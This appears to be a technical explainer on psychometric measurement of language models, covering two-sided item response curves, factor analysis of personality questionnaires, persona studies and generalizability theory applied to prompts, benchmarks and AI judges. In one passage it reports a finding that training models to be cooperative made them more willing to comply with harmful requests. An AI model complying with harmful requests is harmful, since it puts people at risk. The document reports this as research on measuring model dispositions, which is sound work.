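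P = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

This is a hill with its top at the midpoint of the interval. (The two slopes can differ, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use one slope for both sides, which makes the hill symmetric.)

The height of the hill depends on the width of the interval, which is a problem. If r is half the width, both curves equal σ(ar) at the midpoint, so the peak is σ(ar)². With a = 1, that is 0.91 for an interval from −2 to 4 but only 0.39 for an interval from 0 to 1. A model at the midpoint would therefore fail most narrow items, which makes no sense. For example, a weaker preference for red is enough to make a model wrongly choose $100 in a red pot over $101 in a blue one than over $200 in a blue one, but a model with no such preference should get both right.

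Dividing the product by its peak brings the top to 1. However, the narrow item's success probability at its bounds then becomes 0.94, so leaving the interval barely matters. In the 2PL, a model at an item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues want L and U to keep that meaning. They therefore also make the slope steeper for narrow intervals:

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

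The added part is large when r is small and disappears as r grows. The final curve is

P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

| Version, with a = 1 | −2 to 4: midpoint | −2 to 4: bounds | 0 to 1: midpoint | 0 to 1: bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product alone | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Divided by its peak | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Divided by its peak, with the steeper slope | 1 | 0.515 | 1 | 0.525 |

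For the interval from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is exp(1/3), or about 1.40. At the midpoint, θ = 1, each curve equals 0.985, and dividing their product by 0.985² gives exactly 1. At θ = −2, the rising curve equals 0.5 and the falling one is almost 1, so P is 0.5/0.970, or about 0.515. A model at θ = 5, one unit above the upper bound, succeeds about 20% of the time. As long as a = 1, the probability at the bounds stays between 0.5 and 0.566 whatever the width. The formula for a′ is a practical way to get these properties, and no theory of how models make choices implies it.

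If U goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes 1 at every trait level. The interval becomes infinitely wide, so a′ returns to a and the divisor becomes 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − L)), the 2PL with difficulty L, so ability is the special case of a trait that cannot be too strong.

The curve's peak of exactly 1 causes trouble when a program estimates θ. Suppose a model fails one item because it misreads a number. The curve gives a model at that item's midpoint zero probability of failing, so the program has to rule out that value of θ however well it fits the other responses. Several such errors split the scale into separate regions, and a program that improves its estimate in small steps can get stuck in the wrong one. A ceiling slightly below 1, as in the four-parameter logistic model, would avoid this.

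### Reading the interval from the item

GPT-4.1 sets L and U for each item, using a rubric that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote for each disposition. The rubric describes seven levels, from −3 to +3, with examples. GPT-4.1 first identifies the item's unbiased option. It then works outwards from 0 and judges at each level whether a model with that much bias would still choose that option more than half the time. The last level that passes in each direction becomes the bound.

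In one item, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the unbiased choice is the $500. GPT-4.1 put the interval at −1 to +3. A mildly risk-seeking model would still take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble. Even the most cautious model would take the $500, so the upper bound is the top of the rubric.

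Annotation makes the scale independent of which models are tested. An item's interval depends only on its text and the rubric, so a researcher can estimate θ for a single model, and testing more models changes neither the scale nor that estimate. Researchers can also place new items on the scale before any model has answered them. This independence largely answers Voudouris and colleagues' complaint that data-driven IRT is circular.

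The drawback is that validity now depends on the rubric and the annotator. The risk rubric treats the option with the highest expected value as the unbiased choice, which is a poor standard for someone who needs $500 for rent. Every interval also contains 0 because the annotator starts there, so no item can require more caution than neutrality. If GPT-4.1 misjudges how a mildly cautious model would choose, the error affects every model's score and may not be detectable from the responses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do not report how often human annotators would assign the same intervals.

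The bounds also have slightly different meanings in the rubric and the formula. For the $500 item, the formula treats +3 as a real upper limit, so an extremely cautious model at θ = 3 gets a success probability of only 0.54. That model should take the $500 almost every time. Such items tend to make very cautious models look less cautious than they are. The error at the lower bound is smaller. If models switch to the gamble somewhere between −1 and −2, the 50% point lies between those levels, but the formula puts it at −1.

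### Twelve models under instruction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They tested each disposition with about 350 multiple-choice items, easy enough that failures should mostly reflect the disposition and not a lack of ability. Twelve models answered the items with no system prompt and under seven system prompts that asked for levels of the disposition from −3 to +3.

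The researchers call the correlation between the requested level and the estimated θ *steerability*. It was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. These included all twelve combinations for colour and eleven for risk aversion, but only four for extraversion.

A correlation can be high even when the estimates are wrong in level or spacing. Llama 3.2 had a steerability of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its estimates ranged only from −1.64 to −0.18, so it scored as prudent even when prompted to be as opinionated as possible. Llama 3.3 had a steerability of 0.98 on risk aversion, although the prompts for −1 and 0 produced nearly equal estimates (−0.04 and 0.02).

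The low correlations are misleading in a different way. In three of the worst cases, most of the damage comes from a single estimate on the wrong side of zero. Leaving out that level and recalculating from the published estimates gives the last column:

| Model and disposition | Requested level | Estimated θ | Steerability | Without that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, extraversion | −3 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
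| Nemotron-Cascade-14B, extraversion | −3 | 2.74 | 0.12 | about 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, risk aversion | −2 | 3.64 | 0.41 | about 0.9 |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that Nemotron and GPT-4o resist prompts to be introverted. It is at least as likely that the estimation failed, particularly for GPT-4o, whose estimate of 1.44 has a standard error of 1.96. The scoring records whether a model chose the unbiased option, but not which biased option it chose instead. A model that always chooses solitude and one that always chooses company can therefore produce nearly the same failures, which leaves the program little basis for choosing an end of the scale. Another estimate, for o1 when prompted to be extremely prudent, was −13.68 with a standard error of 393.

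Recording the chosen option would usually show whether the model was too cautious or not cautious enough. It would also make the hill-shaped curve unnecessary for many of these items, since that shape comes from scoring whether the choice was good and need not reflect the trait itself. The probability of choosing the *safest* option should rise with risk aversion, so the researcher could measure caution with an ordinary rising curve and decide separately how much caution is desirable.

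### From prompted shifts to defaults

The system prompts give the model explicit decision rules. The one for level +2 of risk aversion instructs it to take the safer option unless the risky one has more than twice its expected value or the safe one guarantees a significant loss. High steerability therefore shows that the model followed the rules and that the annotated intervals put them in roughly the right order. A scale that failed this check would be worthless, but one that passes can still mismeasure a model's default behaviour, which doesn't come from these rules.

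The default estimates give reason for doubt. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which makes it far more reckless than when it was instructed to have an absolute preference for the largest possible gain (−0.27). GPT-4o and o1 both scored −1.34 with a standard error of 0.02, yet their pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means the estimate explains nothing, was −0.03. The program may have got stuck between two values of θ that it had to rule out. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe o1 as leaning towards introversion based on an estimate of −0.94, but its standard error is 1.96.

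For risk aversion, eleven of the twelve default estimates had a pseudo-R² of 0.12 or less. This is partly harmless, because a nearly neutral model gets most items right, which leaves little variation to explain. Even so, such estimates support calling the models "roughly neutral" much better than they support ranking them. The prompted shifts do not validate the default scores. To validate them, a researcher would need to show that they predict what the models do elsewhere without instructions.

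### Predicting answers on other benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether dispositions help predict which items a model will get right. Their baseline was a random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, that used 18 annotated capability demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. Another version also used each item's annotated intervals for the dispositions.

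The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen item that the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. One test used 360 questions about supplied texts, half of them unanswerable, with prompts that made the models more or less willing to guess. On this test, adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by about 0.02.

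A harder test used six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT, the SAT and a civil-service examination, none of them designed around these dispositions. The researchers annotated three dispositions, leaving out colour, and tested twelve models. When the classifier had trained on other items from the same six benchmarks, the intervals raised AUROC by an average of 0.0015, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.38). When the classifier was tested on a benchmark absent from its training data, the intervals raised AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models.

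A gain of 0.019 means that the classifier orders about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. The gain is small, but it occurred on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. The width of the interval also seems to matter. An item that requires strict neutrality and an item to which the disposition is irrelevant have the same midpoint, 0, but very different widths. Replacing each interval with its midpoint lowered the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008, a statistically significant loss under two of the three rounding rules tested.

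The p-value warrants some caution because the test treats the twelve models as independent, although they come from four families and answered the same items. It also provides little evidence about whether the gains would hold on a seventh benchmark, since each model's gain is an average over the same six benchmarks.

More importantly, the classifier received only descriptions of the items, not any model's θ. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4.1's annotations help predict which items a model will fail, which could be true even if the estimated dispositions were worthless. For example, an interval for extraversion might mainly mark items about social situations, which some models fail more often for reasons unrelated to extraversion. The experiment also did not test whether propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues state that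 they do.

To test this directly, a researcher would take each model's default θ from the purpose-built items and use the two-sided curve to predict that model's failures on the outside benchmarks. The researcher would then swap the θs among the models and repeat the predictions. If the new predictions were no worse, the θs would have contributed nothing.

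## Checking how many traits the answers reflect

The 2PL and the two-sided curve both assume that the answers to a set of items depend on a single trait. Factor analysis tests this by finding which answers rise and fall together across respondents. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five this way, so it makes sense to check whether language models' answers fall into the same five groups before interpreting a model's score as neuroticism.

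### From correlations to factors

Suppose four statements about caution correlate like this across a large set of language models:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Item 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Item 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Item 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

With one factor, each standardised answer is x = λθ + ε. The *loading* λ is the correlation between the item and the factor, and it plays much the same role as discrimination in the 2PL. If the noise ε is independent across items, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. The first three items therefore give

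λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so item 1 has a loading of 0.9. The other loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Three items cannot test the one-factor account, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four items have six correlations, so the account can fail. It predicts 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for items 3 and 4, and an observed correlation of 0.75 would mean that those two items share something else.

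In *exploratory* factor analysis, every item can load on every factor, and the researcher names the groups that emerge, as with the three factors in the safety benchmarks. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings are zero. For example, extraversion items might be allowed to load only on extraversion. A program then checks how well the remaining loadings reproduce the correlations.

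Researchers decide how many factors to keep by looking at the *eigenvalues* of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of several uncorrelated directions, with one item's variance as the unit. The largest in the example is about 2.7 out of a total of 4. Even unrelated items produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance, so *parallel analysis* generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used parallel analysis on benchmark scores and kept five factors.

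Confirmatory analysis has fit indices. The statistic χ² measures the gap between the observed correlations and the reproduced ones, and it grows with the sample. If the measurement model is right, χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom, df. Two common indices use the excess:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a baseline model in which no items correlate. Suppose 401 respondents answer 16 items, and a three-factor model gives a χ² of 505 with 101 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is √(404/40,400) = 0.10. If the baseline χ² is 2,140 with 120 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 1 − 404/2,020 = 0.80. The usual cut-offs are an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95, so the three-factor model fails both.

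### A bias that looks like a trait

In a hypothetical example, six statements cover caution, curiosity and sociability, with two statements for each, and the three traits are unrelated across models. Each answer gets 20% of its variance from the relevant trait, 30% from noise and 50% from the model's tendency to favour one end of the scale. This bias is milder than the one Meyer and colleagues found.

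| | All six forward-keyed | One of each pair reverse-keyed, then reverse-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same trait | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Correlation, different traits, same keying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation, different traits, opposite keying | (none) | −0.5 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loadings on the first component | 0.79 for every item | 0.74 if forward-keyed, −0.74 if reverse-keyed |

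In the forward-keyed version, one component explains 62% of the variance and Cronbach's alpha is 0.88. Parallel analysis with 50 models would keep this component, since the largest eigenvalue for six unrelated items is typically around 1.6, and discard the rest. Parallel analysis screens out components that could arise by chance, so it does not remove one produced by a systematic bias toward high numbers. A researcher could easily report a general trait of "engagement" when the models mainly share that bias.

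Reverse-keying half the items makes the bias recognisable in the factor analysis but does not remove it. A factor that separates items by their keying, regardless of their content, almost certainly reflects a response bias.

### The Big Five in the GPT-4 generation

Three early studies looked for human trait structure in models that are now long out of date. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the 60-item BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, to three models under 100 short personas. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) used the older Big Five Inventory with 150 similar personas and another 1,000 built from the demographic details of real people. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and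 Kleinberg (2024) ran three GPT models without personas, about 400 times each, on the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, and on a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadism.

| Study and inventory | Respondents | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, BFI-2 | Llama 2 70B, 100 personas | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | GPT-3.5, 100 personas | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| | GPT-4, 100 personas | 0.53 | 0.12 |
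| | People, on another Big Five inventory | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Petrov and colleagues, BFI | GPT-3.5, 150 generic personas | 0.65* | 0.09 |
| | GPT-4, 150 generic personas | 0.64* | 0.11 |
| | GPT-3.5, 1,000 demographic personas | 0.57* | 0.06 |
| | GPT-4, 1,000 demographic personas | No solution | No solution |
| | People | 0.75* | 0.06 |
| Peereboom and colleagues, HEXACO-60 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 399 runs | Impossible estimates | Impossible estimates |
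| | GPT-4, 387 runs | No solution | No solution |
| | GPT-4 Turbo, 401 runs | Not computable | Not computable |
| | 365 people | 0.75 | 0.07 |

*IFI, a close relative of the CFI. The first three rows are for items asked in separate conversations.

Human answers also miss the CFI cut-off. Personality items tend to load a little on several traits, which confirmatory analysis doesn't allow for, so the human rows are the fair benchmark. The models still do worse than people, though some of the gap in the first study is probably due to its small sample, because with 60 items and only 100 respondents, χ² tends to be too large even when the structure is correct.

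GPT-4's answers mainly failed to separate the traits. When Sühr and colleagues tested each trait on its own, GPT-4's average CFI was 0.74 to 0.78, against 0.79 for people. The larger gap appeared when all five traits were fitted together. Petrov and colleagues likewise found much higher correlations between traits in persona-prompted models than in people. A bias towards agreeing with items could contribute to this. On a different inventory, Sühr and colleagues measured this bias as equivalent to a b of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.3 for GPT-4. GPT-4's alpha was at least 0.90, so alpha revealed none of these problems.

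The RMSEA can also mislead in the other direction, by indicating good fit when the items are only weakly related to the traits. GPT-3.5 with demographic personas matched the human RMSEA of 0.06 even though most of its loadings were below 0.5. When items barely correlate, even a wrong structure produces only small errors in the predicted correlations, a problem psychometricians call the reliability paradox. The weak correlations are unsurprising, because age, sex and income reveal little about personality, so the prompts gave the models little basis for varying their answers by trait.

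The runs without personas support a much narrower conclusion than Peereboom and colleagues' claim that the traits may not exist in language models at all. All 387 runs of GPT-4 share whatever level of honesty it has, so honesty cannot produce correlations between items. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still correlate negatively across runs, as they do in people. It is hard to see why they should if neither trait varies. The answers varied with the items' keying instead. In both models that they could analyse, the first exploratory factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, much like the right-hand column of the invented example.

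### What newer models show

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, come closest to repeating the persona studies with recent models. They gave each model information about real people, such as their earlier survey answers, and asked it to answer a Big Five questionnaire as each person. They then grouped the items by network analysis, which identifies clusters of connected items and serves much the same purpose as factor analysis. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the five expected groups however much information it received. Gpt-oss-120b did so in four of the input conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. So some current models can reproduce the right grouping when they answer as real people, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. For more than half of the items, the connections still differed in strength from those in the human data, and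 they were often stronger. On a second questionnaire, the human answers did not form five clean groups either.

Even with better models, the answers to some questionnaires do not fit the intended factors. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models answered a questionnaire on how students manage their own learning, and the comparative fit index (CFI) for its five intended factors ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

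Comparisons of models in their default states give quite different results. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and computed one score per questionnaire. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores, which is an eigenvalue of about 21 out of 45. Random scores for 50 models would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3.5. The component connected questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and the need for certainty, which one would not expect to measure a single human trait.

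Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim inner experience. Models at one end endorsed more statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and fewer socially desirable ones. Human ratings of the statements support both parts of this interpretation, but six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. A preference for one end of the scale may explain some of the rest. The researchers scored each questionnaire by its own first factor, and on a balanced questionnaire that factor can be this bias, as in the six-item example. Lin describes a related effect, "factorial collapse", in which training towards agreeable answers pushes items that should measure different traits into one general factor.

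### Organised structure, inside and out

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of organised structure. The study used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, on topics such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. The researchers showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student and questionnaire, then compared the correlations between subscales in the model's answers with those in the students' answers. The 14 models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they too are old and small by current standards.

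Larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations more closely but also exaggerated it. When a model's correlations are plotted against the human ones, a slope of 1 means the two sets are equally strong. For instruction-tuned models, the slope rose from about 0.5 in the smallest to 1.53 in Qwen 14B.

One possible reason is that human answers are noisy. If two traits correlate at 0.50 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.40. A model that answered without noise could show the full 0.50, giving a slope of 1.25. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) favours this explanation. It predicted nine other questionnaires from the Big Five answers of 816 people and found slopes near 1 after correcting for the noise. But in the data of Hsu and colleagues, the corrected slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion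 parameters.

Prediction alone could explain much of the excess. If someone guesses people's weights from only their heights, the guesses will correlate perfectly with height, though real weights do not. Similarly, a model given only a student's empathy answers has no information about the other causes of that student's loneliness, so its guesses tie loneliness too closely to empathy. Exaggerated correlations therefore show that a model can predict which traits go together, but they are not evidence that it has those traits.

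Hsu and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each subscale, they gave the model a full set of questionnaire answers with that subscale at its maximum, then at its minimum, and randomised the other answers. The average difference in activations between the two gave a direction for that subscale. They then compared the similarities between the 16 directions with the human correlations between the subscales. In the instruction-tuned models, the two correlated at 0.66 for Qwen 14B, 0.42 for Qwen 7B and 0.37 for Llama 8B. In base models, which have no instruction tuning, the correlation never exceeded 0.14. Similar wording in the questionnaires does not explain the match, since allowing for it changed every model's figure by less than 0.03.

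A model can apparently make these predictions without the organised directions. Qwen 14B's base version also exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, despite a match of only 0.13 between its directions and the human table. A linear probe, a simple statistical predictor trained on the activations, could recover information about the other questionnaires from base models too. These results therefore don't establish that instruction tuning creates something like a personality structure. Hsu and colleagues tried adding such directions to the activations to change the answers. In Llama 8B, one version of this experiment produced effects that matched the human pattern (p = 0.009) and another did not (p = 0.22). Neither version tested whether the model uses the directions when it predicts a student's answers.

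### Three explanations

If *models lack such traits*, changing the model itself should not make different signs of a trait move together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this on behaviour, using another language model to judge the responses. They used prompts, examples and further training to increase one of 24 dispositions at a time in three models, and measured how the others changed. Using exploratory factor analysis, they found three clusters that accounted for about half the variance. This counts against the claim that models have no broad dispositions, but not against the claim that they lack the Big Five. Some of the shared movement may also be unrelated to traits, because the models drifted in characteristic ways whichever disposition the researchers targeted. The explanation that models lack such traits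 would gain support if, after allowing for drift, training a model to double-check its sums made it no more careful about anything else.

If *the items do not fit*, models have stable dispositions that statements about parties and nausea fail to capture. The component found by Plisiecki and colleagues makes this plausible, since models seem to differ partly in whether they will answer as if they had a body and feelings. If this explanation is right, better items should help. Contreras found five replicable factors with items written for language models, but the strict confirmatory CFI was only 0.53. The evidence would be convincing if a structure specified in advance, with balanced keying, fitted models from new developers about as well as the Big Five fits people (a CFI of around 0.75).

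The remaining possibility is that *models reproduce what text says about how traits go together*. This best explains the persona studies, where trait structure appears when the prompt describes a person, is clearer in more capable models, and is exaggerated. A sharper test would use traits that people believe are related but that hardly correlate in data. If models draw on descriptions of people, their answers should show the correlation that people believe in.

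It accounts less well for the effects of training on a model's own behaviour. Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the side effects of fine-tuning from known correlations between human traits. The predictions correlated at only 0.32 with the observed effects, whereas the effects in the three models correlated with one another at about 0.69. Training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. The structure linking these dispositions is largely common to the three models, and most of it does not come from the human pattern.

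## Estimating reliability across prompts, items and runs

A test can measure a single trait and still rank models differently when its wording changes. Its reliability therefore depends on what changes between measurements, which might use different items, different prompts, or the same items and prompt in a new run.

### Alpha and test-retest correlation

Cronbach's alpha concerns new items. If a test has k items with equal variances, and r is the average correlation between two items across respondents, then

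α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Thirty items with an average correlation of 0.26 give an alpha of 0.91. That is roughly how strongly the scores should correlate with scores from another thirty items of the same kind under the same prompt. If all the items are keyed in the same direction, a shared response bias inflates alpha because it looks like consistency. Alpha also provides little information when the prompt determines the answers. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) concludes from alphas above 0.85 that models' questionnaire answers may be considered "real and plausible", but the researchers had told the models to simulate a high or low level of each trait.

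Test-retest correlation measures how stable scores are across occasions. Psychologists give people the same test twice, usually weeks apart, so that mood and circumstances have time to change. Nothing comparable changes in a language model between runs. At temperature zero, a second run repeats the first, apart from irregularities in the computing infrastructure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been however badly the model judged. A higher temperature produces variation, but only from random sampling under one fixed prompt. High values on both measures, such as those Contreras reports for the items written for language models, therefore do not show how much the prompt affects scores.

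That effect can be large. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Ten reruns of one prompt at deterministic settings gave the same answer every time. When they varied the system prompt's tone and its description of the respondent, such as "average" or "typical", 25 of the 29 other versions produced a different answer from the first.

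### Splitting the error into parts

Classical test theory puts everything that makes a score vary into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, gives each source of variation its own term. The researcher first names the *object of measurement*, which is whatever the scores are supposed to distinguish, usually the models. Any measurement condition that could have been otherwise is a *facet*. (These have nothing to do with the facets of a personality trait.)

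Suppose 20 models rate 30 statements about caution under five wordings of the instructions. The models are the object of measurement, and the statements (items) and wordings (prompts) are facets. This design is *crossed*, because every model rates every item under every prompt. If each prompt had its own 30 items, the items would be *nested* in the prompts, and the researcher could not tell whether models readily endorsed an item in general or only under the prompt it came with.

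In the crossed design, each rating is a sum:

x = μ + m + p + i + mp + mi + pi + mpi

Here μ is the overall average, and each other term has its own variance across the study, called a *variance component*. These are invented values:

| Component | What it describes | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| m | How cautious a model is in general | 0.10 |
| p | How far a prompt raises or lowers every model's ratings | 0.05 |
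| i | How readily models endorse an item | 0.20 |
| mp | How far a prompt affects one model more than others | 0.06 |
| mi | How far an item appeals to one model more than others | 0.15 |
| pi | How far a prompt changes an item for every model | 0.02 |
| mpi | The three-way interaction, plus random noise | 0.30 |

The last row combines two things because, with one rating per combination, nothing separates them.

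A program estimates the components from mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by their degrees of freedom. The mean square for models reflects real differences in caution, but it also contains interactions and noise. The program subtracts these, using a formula that Smith, Kline and Kline (2024), in *GeneralizIT*, give for any crossed design:

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mp) − MS(mi) + MS(mpi)] / (nₚnᵢ)

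where nₚ and nᵢ are the numbers of prompts and items. It adds back the last mean square because both subtracted terms contain the same noise. If the four mean squares are 17.85, 2.10, 1.05 and 0.30, the result is 15/150 = 0.10.

### Relative and absolute coefficients

A researcher who only wants to rank the models can ignore a wording that raises everyone's ratings equally. The *relative* coefficient therefore counts as error only the components in which models respond differently:

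Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mp)/nₚ + σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mpi)/(nₚnᵢ)]

A developer who will release a model only if its caution score exceeds 4 also needs the level to be right, and a lenient wording could push a model over the line. The *absolute* coefficient, Φ, adds the remaining components to the error:

σ²(p)/nₚ + σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(pi)/(nₚnᵢ)

With one prompt and thirty items, the relative error is 0.060 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.075, so the relative coefficient is 0.10/0.175 = 0.57. The absolute coefficient is 0.43. Alpha for the same test is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.015) = 0.91, because with only one prompt it includes the interaction between model and prompt in the trait variance. Rerunning the test at temperature zero would give a reliability of 1. All four figures are correct, but only the relative and absolute coefficients account for changes in prompt wording.

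A *decision study* puts different numbers of prompts and items into these formulas to predict how well a new design would work. Each of the following designs collects 150 ratings per model:

| Design | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 30 items, 5 runs | at most 0.60 | at most 0.45 |
| 1 prompt, 150 items | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 prompts, the same 30 items under each | 0.84 | 0.74 |
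| 5 prompts, 30 different items under each | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Extra runs reduce only the random noise, and adding items does not reduce the interaction between model and prompt, which makes up most of the error. The nested design does best because it samples five prompts and 150 items. A researcher might therefore run a small crossed study to estimate the variance components, then use a nested design for the main measurement.

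### A composite safety score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied this analysis to an average of four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal. A scaffold is a program that wraps a model in additional steps. Gringras compared four set-ups: a direct call to the model, a loop in which it reasons and can use simple tools, a second agent that criticises its answer, and "map-reduce", which divides each question into subtasks. Six models produced 60,112 scored responses, but an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras therefore left Gemini 3 Pro out of the generalizability analysis, which used the safety rates of the other five models in 16 conditions each.

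The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the total random variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did relatively badly on another. This share seems to exclude differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect how the models rank. Among individual responses, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation, and its interaction with the model explained 1.9%. A decision study projected that the coefficient would be 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks.

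To see how many benchmarks a reliable average might need, suppose that all the error comes from the interaction between model and benchmark. With four benchmarks,

0.251 = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mb)/4]

so the interaction variance σ²(mb) is about 11.9 times σ²(m). A coefficient of 0.8 requires the error to be a quarter of σ²(m), which takes 4 × 11.9, or about 48, benchmarks. The simplification seems reasonable, since it predicts 0.50 for twelve benchmarks, close to the 0.51 from the full calculation.

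But the estimate of 48 is hardly more certain than the coefficient it is based on. Three benchmarks would be enough if the true coefficient were 0.879, while no number would be enough if it were zero.

The interval is wide because it depends on how much the models differ from one another, and there are only five. Even if their true safety levels were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five values would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Here the program also has to calculate that variance by subtraction. To calculate the interval, Gringras drew five models with replacement 10,000 times and repeated the analysis on each draw. Only about 4% of such draws include all five models. The rest repeat at least one model, and copies of the same model don't differ from each other. The thousands of responses make each safety rate precise,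 but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only five models.

The coefficient also changed with the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini's incomplete results, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records. All three intervals included zero. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using one composite score to decide whether to release a model. That conclusion is right, but the data do not show that the composite is unreliable either.

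Forty-eight benchmarks might not measure a single trait. Gringras chose the four benchmarks to cover distinct safety properties, so a large interaction may mean that models have several dispositions. Averaging over enough benchmarks would then give a repeatable summary of those dispositions.

### Judges, items and reruns

A benchmark's overall score has its own sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a sample from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Three language models judged whether 141 responses from four other models were safe, using several wordings of the judging instructions and repeated runs.

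Differences between the judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Judges disagreeing about particular responses added 16.7%, and judges reacting differently to the wording added 12.4%. The wording alone and random variation between runs each contributed less than 0.5%. Individual judgements varied noticeably from run to run, but averaging over many responses removed nearly all of that noise.

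Messing used these components to compare designs. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, uses no judge, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the design the decision study recommended.

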